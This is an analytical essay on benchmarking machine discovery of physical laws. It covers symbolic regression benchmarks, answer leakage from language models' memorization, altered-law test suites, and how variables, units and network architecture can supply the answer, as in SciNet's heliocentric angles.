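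In *AI theorist? Not yet*, a commentary on AI Feynman, the physicist Ilya Nemenman (2020) agreed that the program was very effective at finding textbook equations in simulated data. But he objected that for gravitation it needed the units of G, which Newton did not have, and about a million rows of data. It also often failed once the noise reached one part in 10,000, and few experiments are that precise. Udrescu and Tegmark had added noise only to the output, but a real experimenter would also mismeasure the masses and distances.

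The noise problem was at least partly fixable. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reported that the improved version typically tolerated orders of magnitude more noise. A benchmark of physics equations can't answer Nemenman's harder question, which was what symmetries a program should look for in fields such as biology, where there may be no reason to expect the ones that physicists rely on.

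### SRBench and its definition of a solution

William La Cava and colleagues set up SRBench in 2021 to test many programs under the same conditions. According to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), the first version compared 14 symbolic regression methods with seven standard machine-learning models. It used 122 "black-box" datasets with no known formula, 62 of them from a single family of synthetic problems. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) counts another 130 problems with known formulas, from the Feynman collection and a smaller set of differential equations.

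For problems with a known formula, SRBench has two scores. It counts a formula as accurate if its R² on held-out data is above 0.999, and as a solution if algebra software can show that it differs from the true formula only by an added constant or only by a constant factor. For F = μN, the formulas μN + 2 and 3μN would both count as solutions, but μN + 0.01μ² would not. La Cava and colleagues also tested the programs with noise of 0.1%, 1% and 10% in the output.

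AI Feynman solved 53% of the Feynman equations, the highest rate of any method tested, compared with 100% in its developers' own test. The result likely depended heavily on tuning and running conditions. A lack of units would explain little of the gap, since the program had solved 93% without them.

*ERBench* (2026) argues that new programs can no longer be compared fairly because SRBench's data are public. Developers can tune a program on the test equations, as Udrescu and Tegmark did with their first 100.

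### Realistic ranges and useless columns

Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, found several faults in the Feynman collection. When every input is a random number between 1 and 5, F = μN (the force of friction) and F = qE (the force on a charge in an electric field) produce the same kind of table, so the collection contains one problem twice. About a quarter of the problems have at least one duplicate. Some inputs that should be whole numbers are fractions. The tables also include only variables that appear in the equation, whereas an experimenter who didn't know the law of friction might record the object's speed and contact area too.

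They rebuilt the 120 tables with constants fixed at their true values and variables in standard units, with values usually spread over two powers of ten. They then made a second version with one to three dummy variables, which are columns of random numbers unrelated to the output. AI Feynman's solution rate fell from 53% on the original data to 9% on the new tables without dummy variables. The rate for DSR, which trains a neural network to propose formulas, fell only from 19% to 16%.

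The table below gives their percentages as numbers of problems out of 120. uDSR combines DSR's approach with several others, and PySR is the program that Lemos and colleagues used.

| Program | Accurate, no dummies | Solved, no dummies | Accurate, with dummies | Solved, with dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 15 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| DSR | 51 | 19 | 52 | 4 |
| uDSR | 70 | 24 | 37 | 6 |
| PySR | 57 | 32 | 11 | 8 |

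Dummies made DSR's formulas much worse without making them less accurate. For the friction law with one dummy x, it returned

μN × exp(−x²/(N + x)) × cos(μx).

Some dummy columns contain extremely small numbers. If x is close to zero, both extra factors are almost exactly 1, and the formula fits as well as μN does. A researcher who didn't know the law could catch this by deleting the column and checking whether the fit gets worse.

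Matsubara and colleagues also wanted a score that gives partial credit. They draw each formula as a tree of operations, variables and constants, count the parts someone would have to insert, delete or rename to get the true tree, and divide by the size of the true tree. The result can't exceed 1. In a study with 23 volunteers, this edit distance agreed moderately with people's judgments of how close a formula was to the true one (a correlation of −0.42), while R² didn't agree at all. The study used only problems where the two scores favoured different formulas, which probably sharpened the contrast.

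The edit distance penalizes small errors in short laws heavily. The tree for μN has only three parts. With the dummy variable included, AI Feynman returned 0.999μN + 0.159x, which has five more. This formula gets the worst possible score of 1, the same as a completely wrong one, even though a physicist would find it very useful.

I would also not read AI Feynman's fall to 9% as purely the effect of realism.

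Fixing the constants removed some columns, but the program still had to find awkward numbers such as 8.854 × 10⁻¹². Unlike Eureqa, it could not adjust numbers inside a formula. A physicist would have switched to more convenient units first. Some of the new ranges are also unrealistic. For the speed of sound, atmospheric pressure is listed as 5 to 15 millionths of a pascal, but the real value is about 100,000 pascals.

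### Two formulas that fit the same data

Matsubara and colleagues warn that a narrow range of inputs can make Einstein's relativity indistinguishable from the older physics of Galileo. Suppose a train moves at speed u and a passenger walks forward at speed v relative to the train. The passenger's speed relative to the ground is

u + v according to Galileo, and (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²) according to Einstein,

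where c is the speed of light. If both speeds are at most a thousandth of c (300 km/s), the two formulas differ by at most one part in a million. Even if the speeds are spread evenly from zero to 15% of c, Galileo's formula has an R² of 0.9992 on data from Einstein's, which is high enough to count as accurate in SRBench. At half the speed of light each, Galileo's formula gives c and Einstein's gives 0.8c. At 0.9c each, they give 1.8c and 0.994c.

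A program that finds u + v from data on slow objects has found a good law for those objects, but its score would not show that the law fails for fast ones. In noiseless data, u + v still differs from Einstein's formula in the later decimal places, so a program that requires an exact fit could find Einstein's formula. Measurements with 1% noise would hide that difference at low speeds.

The rebuilt tables have this problem too. One of the hard equations is the relativistic Doppler effect, which describes how motion changes the frequency ω of light:

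ω₀ = ω √(1 − v²/c²) / (1 + (v/c) cos θ).

The speeds in this table run from 100 to 10,000 km/s, at most a thirtieth of the speed of light, while the frequencies vary by a factor of 100. The formula ω₀ = ω, which leaves out the Doppler effect, has an R² of about 0.9999 on these data, so it would count as accurate, though not as a solution.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have raised the recovery rates on these problems, partly by changing how they score answers. PySR had solved 32 of the 120 problems, or 26.7%. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) accepts more equivalent ways of writing each formula and reports 44.7% for PySR. Another program, TiSR, reached 69.4% under the new rules. The comparison leaves out three problems that caused software trouble.

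*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) updated SRBench with 25 methods and 24 data sets, and no method did best on all of them. Half the data sets are black-box problems. The other half are first-principles problems, which come from well-known physical relationships, and several use the original historical measurements. Only one method recovered a first-principles equation, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and the logarithm of their pulsation period.

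For Kepler's third law, the closest formula was

1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where a is the planet's distance and tanh is a function that levels off at large values. Its R² was 1.00, but the table has only six planets, and Aldeia and colleagues held out a quarter of each data set for testing, so at most two planets decided that score. Converted back to years using the averages and spreads of all six planets, the formula implies that no planet can take longer than roughly 40 years to go around the Sun. Uranus takes 84.

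The benchmark made this problem harder than it was for BACON. Aldeia and colleagues standardized every column, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. The law P = a^(3/2) then becomes A(a + B)^(3/2) − C, with three extra constants, so a program that favors short formulas is less likely to select it. The programs did better on the Titius–Bode rule, which isn't a physical law. They returned 0.34e^(1.51n) − 0.87, which has essentially the same form as the rule.

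Researchers have also started to score more than recovery. *SRBench++* added experts' judgments of the formulas, and *ERBench* notes that the 2025 edition of SRBench ranks programs by predictive accuracy. Famous equations are a poor test for language models, which may remember them. Matsubara and colleagues left out ChatGPT because they didn't know what data its developers had trained it on.

### What a recovery rate measures

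Every problem in the Feynman collection has a short formula that the usual symbols can express, and the data include a column for each variable in it. The recovery rate therefore estimates only how often the search finds a formula that exists, after people have decided what to measure. This is useful because a program that can't find F = μN in a clean table is unlikely to find anything harder. But the rate also depends on how many easy or duplicate equations the collection contains, so recovering 70% of one collection doesn't mean a 70% chance of finding the next law.

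These benchmarks are a much weaker test of specificity, because every problem has an equation to recover. A simple control would be to delete a column that the law needs. For example, no formula in μ alone gives the force of friction, so if N were deleted, a good program should report that it found nothing. Udrescu and Tegmark came close to testing this when they added noise, since they set the program's tolerances so that it would return nothing rather than an approximate formula. They report the highest noise level at which the program still recovered each equation, but not how often it returned a wrong formula above that level.

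Someone looking for an unknown law can check whether a formula fits the data but not whether it is correct, so they need to know how often a formula that fits well is correct. The results of Matsubara and colleagues give a rough estimate. Assuming that every correct formula also counted as accurate, 32 of PySR's 57 accurate formulas were correct when the data had no dummy variables, and only 4 of DSR's 52 were correct when it did.

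## Altered laws and models that remember the answer

A symbolic regression program starts each problem from scratch, but a large language model's training text usually contains Newton's law of gravitation many times. If the model returns F = Gm₁m₂/r², it may have inferred the law from the data, or it may have matched the variable names to a law it remembered. The formula is the same either way, so a known-answer test that scores only the final formula can't show how the model got it.

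This is a form of answer leakage. Lemos and colleagues could list the physics they had built into their network, but nobody can list everything a language model has retained from its training text. Researchers have mostly responded by measuring what models have memorized or by changing the law so that the memorized answer is wrong.

### Asking for the formula without the data

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly measured models' memory of published formulas. They collected 118 problems from research papers in six disciplines. Each problem has real data and at least one published formula. To test memory, they withheld the data and asked a model to write down the standard formula. The model received only a description of the quantity to predict and of the inputs, including their names, units and typical ranges.

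Each model made five attempts, and a separate language model, GPT-4.1, compared each attempt with the best published formula. Coefficients could differ, but the exponents, variables and number of terms had to match. Huang and colleagues counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the five attempts matched.

Of the formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen audited models, 61 by only some of them, and 46 by none. The 11 include the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, recalled the fewest formulas (15.3%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most (44.1%).

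Huang and colleagues also ran the audit on the textbook equations of the AI Feynman collection, using ten OpenAI models. On average, the models recalled 58.8% of the textbook equations, compared with 28.3% of the research formulas. GPT-6 recalled 76.0% of the textbook equations. A language model could therefore get a respectable recovery rate on that collection without using any of the data.

Some of the matches may come from reasoning about units rather than memory, so "recalled" is slightly imprecise. The coefficient of friction has no units and the normal force is a force, so μN is the obvious guess for the force of friction even for someone who has never seen the formula.

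The audit could also miss formulas that a model remembers. The prompt asked for the most commonly cited formula, so a model got no credit for a correct second guess. Huang and colleagues partly checked this by accepting any published formula with an R² of at least 0.9, which raised the recall rate by only about half a percentage point. But seeing the data might still help a model recall a formula it only partly remembers. No model reliably produced any of the 46 formulas from a description, but that doesn't prove they were missing from the training text.

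### Parallel worlds

The same 118 problems have a second version with an altered law:

1. Several AI agents propose changes to the structure of a published formula. For example, they might take a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and add a term for the energy that rock absorbs along the way. A judge chooses one proposal, based on its simplicity, its physical plausibility and its consistency with the original problem.
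2. Huang and colleagues fit the altered law to the real data and build a simulator around it. The simulator adds noise that resembles the scatter in the real measurements, reduced where necessary so that the law still explains about 90% of the variation.
3. The tested model starts with no data. It chooses inputs in up to ten rounds of experiments and then submits a formula.
4. The formula scores 0.5 if it has the published form, 0.75 if it also has most of the added terms, and 1 if it has the complete altered structure.

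Models recovered at least the published form in 92% of runs on the 11 problems whose formulas every model had recalled, and in 61% of runs on the 46 that none had recalled. Familiarity didn't help them find the complete altered law, which they found in only 12% to 13% of runs in every group. For the Beer–Lambert law, all fourteen models found the published form, but none found the rest of the altered law.

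Familiarity may even have made models less likely to find the complete law. Among runs that reached the published form, about one in seven went on to find the complete law on the familiar problems, compared with about one in five on the unfamiliar ones. Models may be more likely to stop searching once they find a familiar formula. However, there were only 11 familiar problems, and the terms added to them may have been harder to find.

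The averages also combine models with very different results. GPT-6 found the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of the 46 unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o-mini never found one. Because the added terms were new, GPT-6's result is fairly good evidence that a current model can infer structure it could not have copied from a paper.

In the version with real data, models beat the best published formula in 36% of runs on the 46 unfamiliar problems and in 12% on the 11 familiar ones. Formulas often become famous because they fit well, which also makes them hard to beat, so the lower rate on familiar problems doesn't necessarily mean that memory holds models back.

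Fit was also a poor guide to physical validity. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, judging validity with checklists drawn from the source papers. The better-fitting formula was the more valid one 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. In a problem about neutron capture by gold, the best-fitting formula, from Qwen3.7-Max, contained a resonance near 47 electronvolts that wasn't in the data.

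### Rearranging a law and altering it

*LLM-SRBench* (2025), from April of that year, tried to block recall in two ways. Of its 239 problems, 111 are known physical laws in an unfamiliar arrangement, and 128 combine known scientific terms with invented ones. As *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the first kind, the benchmark's developers pick one of a law's inputs and solve the equation for it. Newton's law of gravitation could become

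r = √(G m₁m₂ / F),

with the distance as the quantity to predict. The best combination of method and language model scored only 31%.

Rearranging is a weak defence, because a model can recall the original law and do the algebra itself. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *NewtonBench* and change the laws instead. They made 108 altered laws from 12 textbook ones, including gravitation, refraction and radioactive decay, by replacing operations or numbers, such as exponents. One or two edits give an easy law, and each harder level adds one or two more.

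Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the model chooses the law's inputs and gets the output. For gravitation, it might set two masses and a distance and get the force. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, such as an orbit. The model is given the system's other equations and has to work backwards from the motion to the law. An answer is correct if it has the same form as the altered law, whatever the value of the constant.

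Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models in October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 75.9% overall. It found 87.5% of the hard laws in the simplest setting, so it wasn't just reproducing textbook formulas. It found 40.3% of the same laws when they were placed inside the most complex systems. The second-best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 69.4% to 16.7%. For these models, working backwards through a system was a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar law.

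Later scores on *NewtonBench* are harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues published its laws, and newer models may have seen them in training. Yu, Feng and colleagues reported a score of 72.1% in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* in November 2026. They used Muse-Glimmer-30B, a fairly small model, with software that records hypotheses and the evidence for and against them. The model scored 66.5% without such a record.

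Yu and colleagues also classified the mistakes of another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 15.7% of its *NewtonBench* runs, it kept a hypothesis after recognizing evidence against it, and the added software reduced this to 9.5%. A model stuck on a remembered law would make this mistake, but the category covers any hypothesis, remembered or not. Claims that the model's own data didn't support were more common, at 25.1%.

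### Gravity with a different exponent

Huang and colleagues illustrate the altered laws of *NewtonBench* with a version of gravity that weakens more slowly with distance:

F = G′m₁m₂ / r^1.5.

Suppose a model remembers Newton's law and wants to know whether it holds in this world. One measurement of the force can't settle the matter, because the constant is unknown and either law fits a single reading with a suitable value of it. Many experiments would also be wasted:

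| Observation | Newton's law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Force after doubling one mass | 2 times as strong | 2 times as strong |
| Force at 4 times the distance | 1/16 as strong | 1/8 as strong |
| Period of a circular orbit at 4 times the radius | 8 times as long | 5.7 times as long |
| Angle between closest approaches on a nearly circular orbit | 360° | 294° |

If a model varied only the masses, its data would fit the wrong law perfectly. Changing the distance reveals the exponent, because the force falls by a factor of 8 when the distance grows by a factor of 4, and log 8 / log 4 = 1.5.

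The last row needs only one orbit and no knowledge of the constant or the star's mass, because the path closes into an ellipse under Newton's law but not under the altered one.

A formula can score well on data from the altered law and still be wrong. If the masses vary evenly from 1 to 5 and the distance only from 1 to 2, Newton's law with a refitted constant has an R² of about 0.97 on that data. Most of the variation comes from the masses, which both laws treat identically. A model biased toward Newton's law could easily treat the remaining 3% as noise.

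In this example, remembering the original law still helps a lot. A model that assumes the altered law is Newton's with a new exponent already has the product of the masses and knows that distance goes in the denominator. It only has to find the exponent, and two measurements are enough.

The units of the constant can also reveal the answer. Zheng and colleagues adjust them so that the equation stays dimensionally consistent. Here G′ would have units of m^2.5 kg⁻¹ s⁻², and anyone who knew that could work out the exponent without an experiment.

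### Hiding the context or the variables

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) has 97 interactive problems. It keeps the physics the same and varies how much background information a model receives about each problem. If a model finds a law when it knows that the inputs are masses and a distance, but fails when they are unnamed numbers, its success depended on prior knowledge.

This comparison can use real laws, so nobody has to invent an unnatural one. But a model may still remember those laws without the context, and might recognize an inverse square in unlabelled numbers. Three language models from 2025 failed to do so when Vafa and colleagues asked them for forces, but later models might succeed. Removing context also takes away help that any physicist would have.

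Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, object that both of these benchmarks give away most of the structure of the problem. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) likewise describes *NewtonBench* as a setting in which the relevant variables are already known. (Wiemann and colleagues go too far when they write that *NewtonBench* only shifts the parameters of known laws, since its edits can also turn an addition into a multiplication.)

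Their own benchmark, from May 2026, has 22 simulated worlds. Some have forces that fade faster than any power of distance, some have forces that change over time, and some contain invisible particles. The model places test particles, chooses their starting velocities and charges, and receives their noisy trajectories. It isn't told what kind of force to expect or whether anything is hidden. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion.

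A model passes a world if its program's error is below 10% of the variance of the test trajectories and another language model gives its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a human-written rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 did best among eleven models, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50.0% in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately but passed fewer worlds, 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% in at least one of five.

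The strongest models mostly failed where something was hidden, such as invisible matter or an extra dimension. GPT-5.5's explanations also stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, although its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers. The judge was a Claude model, which could have favoured Claude's explanations. The researchers point out that the judge gave GPT-5.5 the higher scores in three of the four experiment budgets, which makes simple favouritism less likely.

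The opening prompt in *DiscoverPhysics* tells the model that the laws may differ from our own. The warning is fair, but it could cause the opposite error, in which a model reports strange physics in an ordinary world. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026) includes a scene that could catch this. Fourteen of its fifteen basic scenes each change one physical law, and the other is a room with ordinary mechanics, three balls and a grey tile that does nothing. Any new law a model reports there is a false discovery. One scene is too few to estimate how often that happens, but it tests specificity, which most of these benchmarks don't.

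### How natural an altered law is

Altered laws achieve their designers' main goal of exposing memorized answers, because a model that only reproduces the textbook law gets the wrong answer. It is less clear whether altered laws resemble unknown ones.

The tests' closeness to textbook laws is less of a flaw than it may seem, because physicists also tend to start from an accepted law and look for a correction. The terms that Huang and colleagues add to published formulas resemble such corrections. The tests provide less evidence about cases where the accepted form is no help. The worlds with hidden particles come closer to those cases, and models did worse on them.

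An altered law may also be too strange. An inverse-square law has a simple geometric explanation in three-dimensional space, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere, whose area grows as r². An exponent of 1.5 has no such explanation, and nobody has changed the rest of physics to fit it. A model with good priors about physics should assign it a low probability, so the test may penalize an inductive bias that would be useful in the real world. Zheng and colleagues had three subject experts create the laws under plausibility guidelines, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Huang and colleagues used AI agents to propose theirs, and other language models may guess such laws more easily than a law of nature.

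Altered laws also have a short shelf life once they are public, so Wiemann and colleagues keep 11 of their 22 worlds private.

### Models trained only on old text

Another way to prevent recall is to leave the law unaltered but remove it from the training text. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) discuss one such proposal, the "1911 cutoff" test from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. As they describe it, researchers would remove general relativity from a model's training data, supply only earlier observations and some consistency constraints, and check whether the model arrives at principles like Einstein's. They cite a recent attempt called "Machina Mirabilis".

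Such a test would use a natural law that the model hasn't seen, which none of the altered worlds can do. But the answer could easily leak. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he published the idea behind general relativity, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Training text that ends in 1911 would therefore contain much of the reasoning that led to the theory. Later editions and modern editors' notes could also be included by mistake with the old books. Researchers also know which observations turned out to matter, and mentioning the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit in a prompt would be a strong hint.

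A failure to find general relativity would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so the model would probably be weaker in every respect. Researchers could check this by giving it problems that physicists of 1911 could already solve. If it couldn't solve those, its failure to find general relativity would be weak evidence about whether models can discover new laws.

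## How variables, units and architecture supply the answer

Deleting a law from a model's training text closes only one route for answer leakage. Experimenters have supplied parts of known laws in at least seven other ways:

| Route | Case | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen variables | AI Feynman's table for planetary orbits had a column for eccentricity | The orbit is an ellipse |
| Coordinates | BACON.3 received angles as seen from the Sun | Planets go around the Sun |
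| Units | AI Feynman received the units of G | Gravity falls with the square of the distance |
| Architecture | Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into their graph network | How the force depends on the masses, once the accelerations are known |
| Training data | JPL had computed that network's orbits from Newton's law | Smooth paths that follow the law at every step |
| Probe target | Kashiwa and colleagues compared their networks' internal values with the magnetization and the energy | Which quantities to look for |
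| Stopping rule | Ha and Jeong changed the data after ConservNet had found only angular momentum | There was a second law to find |

Anyone who opens the table can see a column for eccentricity. Units are easier to overlook, although they can determine most of a law's form before the program reads any numbers.

### What the units of G give away

Suppose a program has to find the force F between two bodies, and its only inputs are G, the masses m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. Force has units of kg m s⁻², and G has units of m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². The program can try a product Gᵃ × (mass)ᵇ × rᶜ and match its units to those of force one at a time:

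- Seconds: −2 = −2a, so a = 1.
- Metres: 1 = 3a + c, so c = −2.
- Kilograms: 1 = −a + b, so b = 2.

The ratio m₂/m₁ has no units, so the force may depend on it in any way at all. The most general formula is therefore

F = (G m₁² / r²) f(m₂/m₁),

where f is an unknown function of one variable. The inverse square is already there. A program that worked this way could "discover" it from measurements that were all made at the same distance.

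Little remains to be learned from the data. If m₁ is the mass of a falling body, and the body's acceleration F/m₁ doesn't depend on m₁, then m₁ f(m₂/m₁) can't depend on m₁ either. So f is proportional to m₂/m₁, which gives Newton's law up to a constant.

The units of G come from its definition as Fr²/(m₁m₂), which presupposes the law. Stating those units therefore amounts to stating the exponent, as with the altered gravity in *NewtonBench*. Without G, the program could not write any dimensionally consistent formula, because the units of force include seconds and those of mass and distance do not. It could detect that something was missing but could not identify it.

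Units can help someone find a law without leaking the answer. The period of a pendulum might depend on its length l, its mass, the acceleration due to gravity g, and the size of the swing. Matching units shows that the period is √(l/g) times a function of the size of the swing, and that it doesn't depend on mass. The units of g come from watching objects fall, so someone who didn't know the pendulum law could have made the same argument.

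### SciNet's narrow middle layer

Architecture can have a similar effect, and the best-known example is a network called SciNet. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, designed it to imitate how a physicist summarizes an experiment:

1. An encoder network receives the observations, such as 50 positions of a swinging pendulum.
2. It compresses them into a few numbers, which are the values of the neurons in a narrow middle layer.
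3. A decoder network receives those numbers and a question, such as "where will the pendulum be at time t?"
4. The decoder outputs an answer, and training adjusts both networks to make it correct.

The decoder never receives the observations, so the middle layer must contain everything the answer requires. Researchers can then examine the few numbers in that layer instead of thousands of weights.

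For a damped pendulum, Iten and colleagues gave their network three middle neurons. One came to store the damping, another the spring constant (which sets the frequency), and the third stayed almost constant. The data helped produce this good result, because the researchers had varied the spring constant and the damping independently and kept the mass, amplitude and starting phase fixed. Training also penalized correlations between the stored numbers, which favours quantities that the researchers varied independently. They acknowledge that their results assume uncorrelated sampling.

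In another test, a free particle hits a particle on a rotating rod. With both masses and the rod's length equal to 1, the total angular momentum is J = ω − v, where ω is the rod's angular velocity and v is the free particle's velocity along one axis. After the collision, the free particle's velocity along that axis is v′ and the rod's angular velocity is J + v′. The question input included the free particle's path after the collision, which determines v′. The network's one middle neuron therefore had to supply only J, and Iten and colleagues found J there.

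### Why the stored angles were heliocentric

SciNet's best-known test used the angles of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth. The network received both angles for one week and had to predict them for up to 50 following weeks. It stored one number in each of its two middle neurons, and it could get from one week to the next only by adding a constant to each number. Training chose the constants. The decoder then turned the stored numbers into angles as seen from Earth.

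Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations, spanning roughly Copernicus's lifetime, with Earth and Mars moving at constant speeds on circles. The network's typical error was below 0.4% of a full turn, or about 1.4°. They plotted the network's two stored numbers against the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun and found that each number was a weighted sum of those angles.

The rule about adding constants largely explains this. On circular orbits, Earth moves about 6.9° a week around the Sun and Mars about 3.7°. Seen from Earth, the Sun also advances 6.9° a week, but Mars's motion varies from about 4.9° forward a week, when it is on the far side of the Sun, to about 2.5° backward, when Earth overtakes it. A number that grows by the same amount every week therefore can't be Mars's angle as seen from Earth. The two heliocentric angles do grow steadily, and so does any weighted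 sum of them, which is why the network could store mixtures.

A commentary in APS Physics, the American Physical Society's magazine, praised SciNet for becoming heliocentric "without explicitly being told to do so". That is literally true, since nobody gave the network a heliocentric angle. Iten and colleagues are more careful, saying that SciNet uses these angles when "forced" to find variables that change very simply. They also note that some systems may have no such variables, and suggest then trying increasingly complicated update rules until the predictions become accurate.

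### Marcus and Davis's criticism

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis criticized the Copernicus claim in *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (*Nautilus*, 2019). They called the system "a calculator, not a discoverer" and argued that it had only extracted two numbers. People recognized these as angles around the Sun, but, they argued, nothing in the network distinguished them from masses, electric charges, or angles around two different centres.

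The remark about two centres is stronger than it sounds, because Ptolemy's Earth-centred model uses the same two angles. The arrow from Earth to Mars is the arrow from Earth to the Sun plus the arrow from the Sun to Mars. Arrows can be added in either order, and Ptolemy in effect added these the other way round, with a large circle centred on Earth and a smaller circle, the epicycle, carried along it. In the simplified circular version, the arrow on the large circle always points the same way as the one from the Sun to Mars, and the arrow on the epicycle points the same way as the one from Earth to the Sun. A Ptolemaic astronomer could therefore have taken SciNet's stored numbers as confirmation of his own theory. The experiment did simplify the data by recovering two steady rotations, but the heliocentric label came from the choice of probe target.

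Marcus and Davis also objected to SciNet's data, which left out Mars's motion above and below the plane of Earth's orbit. Mars's orbit is tilted by 1.8° to Earth's, so by their figures Mars can appear 5.5° away from that plane when seen from Earth. Ptolemy's measurements were mostly accurate to about 0.1°, so he and Copernicus both had to explain this motion.

The constant speeds matter even more for the result. The real Mars's heliocentric angle changes about 45% faster at its closest point to the Sun than at its farthest, so it doesn't grow by a constant each week. If SciNet had been trained on real positions, it would probably have stored the angle of an imaginary Mars moving at a constant speed, which can differ from the real angle by almost 11°, and the decoder would have corrected the difference.

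Iten and colleagues' paper partly answers these objections. They concede that extracting human insight from the stored numbers remains difficult. They also point out that someone with no hypothesis could still learn from how many numbers the network needs, or change one by hand and see how the output changes. They defend simulated data on the grounds that experiments have thoroughly tested classical mechanics. This defense doesn't cover the circular orbits, since classical mechanics gives ellipses.

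### Dropping the rule about constants

Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, repeated the Copernicus test without requiring the stored numbers to grow steadily. The numbers could change according to any differential equation, which a small network had to learn. They tried one to four middle neurons and kept two, the smallest number that predicted well. The network again stored weighted sums of the heliocentric angles, and the rates of change it learned were constant to within about 10%.

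This is better evidence than the original. On these orbits, the two angles seen from Earth determine where both planets are, so they also obey their own differential equation, although a complicated one. The network could have kept those angles but ended up with the steadily growing ones, presumably because a constant rate is easiest for a small network to learn. However, the planets still moved in circles at constant speed, so the simplicity was in the data even after Li and colleagues had removed it from the architecture.

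Their test on Newton's gravity leaks in a less obvious way. The network received an object's distance from a central mass M and learned an equation for how that distance changes. Li and colleagues measured distance in units of GM/v₀², where v₀ is the starting speed, which reduces the equation to

d²r/dt² = (1/r²)(r₀²/r − 1),

where r₀ is the starting distance. For a single star and a single starting speed, this is just a change of scale. But the same units would make orbits around different stars look alike only if the force is inverse-square, so a researcher who didn't know the law could not have chosen them for that purpose. They also fed r₀ to the network at every step. In these units r₀ equals the angular momentum, so the network received a conserved quantity for free.

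### Starting from video

Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and others at Columbia University tried to do without chosen variables. Lipson had worked on Eureqa, which received the angles of a pendulum's arms. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), published in final form as *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues gave their network raw video. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, although two are enough to describe the state of a swinging pendulum.

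Their method has two stages. First, a network learns to predict the next two frames from the last two, passing the information through a middle layer that is much smaller than a frame but larger than necessary. The researchers then count neighbouring outputs of this layer to estimate how many variables it uses. If the outputs lie on a two-dimensional surface, doubling the search distance around one of them finds four times as many neighbours, and in four dimensions it finds sixteen times as many. In the second stage, another network compresses the middle layer to that many numbers, which the researchers call neural state variables.

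The estimates come from the appendix by Chen and colleagues. The last two columns show two ways of rounding them.

| System | True number | Estimate | Nearest whole number | Nearest even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.19 | 2 | 2 |
| Chemical spiral wave | 2 | 2.16 | 2 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 5 | 4 |
| Swinging sticks | 4 | 4.89 | 5 | 4 |
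| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 5 | 6 |

Rounding to the nearest whole number gives five variables for all three of the harder systems, which is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead rounded to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs, and this makes every count correct. The rule is sound for pendulums but not for every moving system. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), a later study of the same problem, includes fluid flow past a cylinder, which needs three variables, a count that rounding to an even number can't produce.

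The researchers also compared five ways of estimating the count and preferred the one that did best on these six systems. The other four gave estimates between 2.66 and 6.33 for circular motion. Picking a method by its performance on known cases is ordinary calibration, but the six systems are then no longer an independent test of the method.

Nobody knows the correct number of variables for the other videos. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the program returned 8 for an air dancer (a fabric figure above a fan), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. Chen and colleagues can say only that the ranking looks reasonable.

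Interpreting the variables was harder still. For the double pendulum, two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms. Chen said that the team had tried to match the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but that "nothing seemed to match perfectly". Each restart of the program also gave the same number of variables but different ones. A small network trained on known values could estimate the arms' angles from all four variables together, with errors of about 10°, so the variables did contain much of the familiar information in some form.

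A system has infinitely many valid sets of state variables, so it would be surprising if an unconstrained network picked the textbook ones. SciNet's variables were recognizable largely because Iten and colleagues had constrained them. Researchers in the later video study called their unconstrained variables "highly disorganized" and added a constraint too, requiring the variables to change smoothly over time. Smoothness is a fairly mild requirement, since it doesn't depend on which law the system obeys.

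### Controls that measure leakage

Researchers can measure how much a choice contributed. The table shows four controls applied to a program that searches for Newton's law of gravitation and is given the units of G.

| Control | What to do | Sign of leakage |
|---|---|---|
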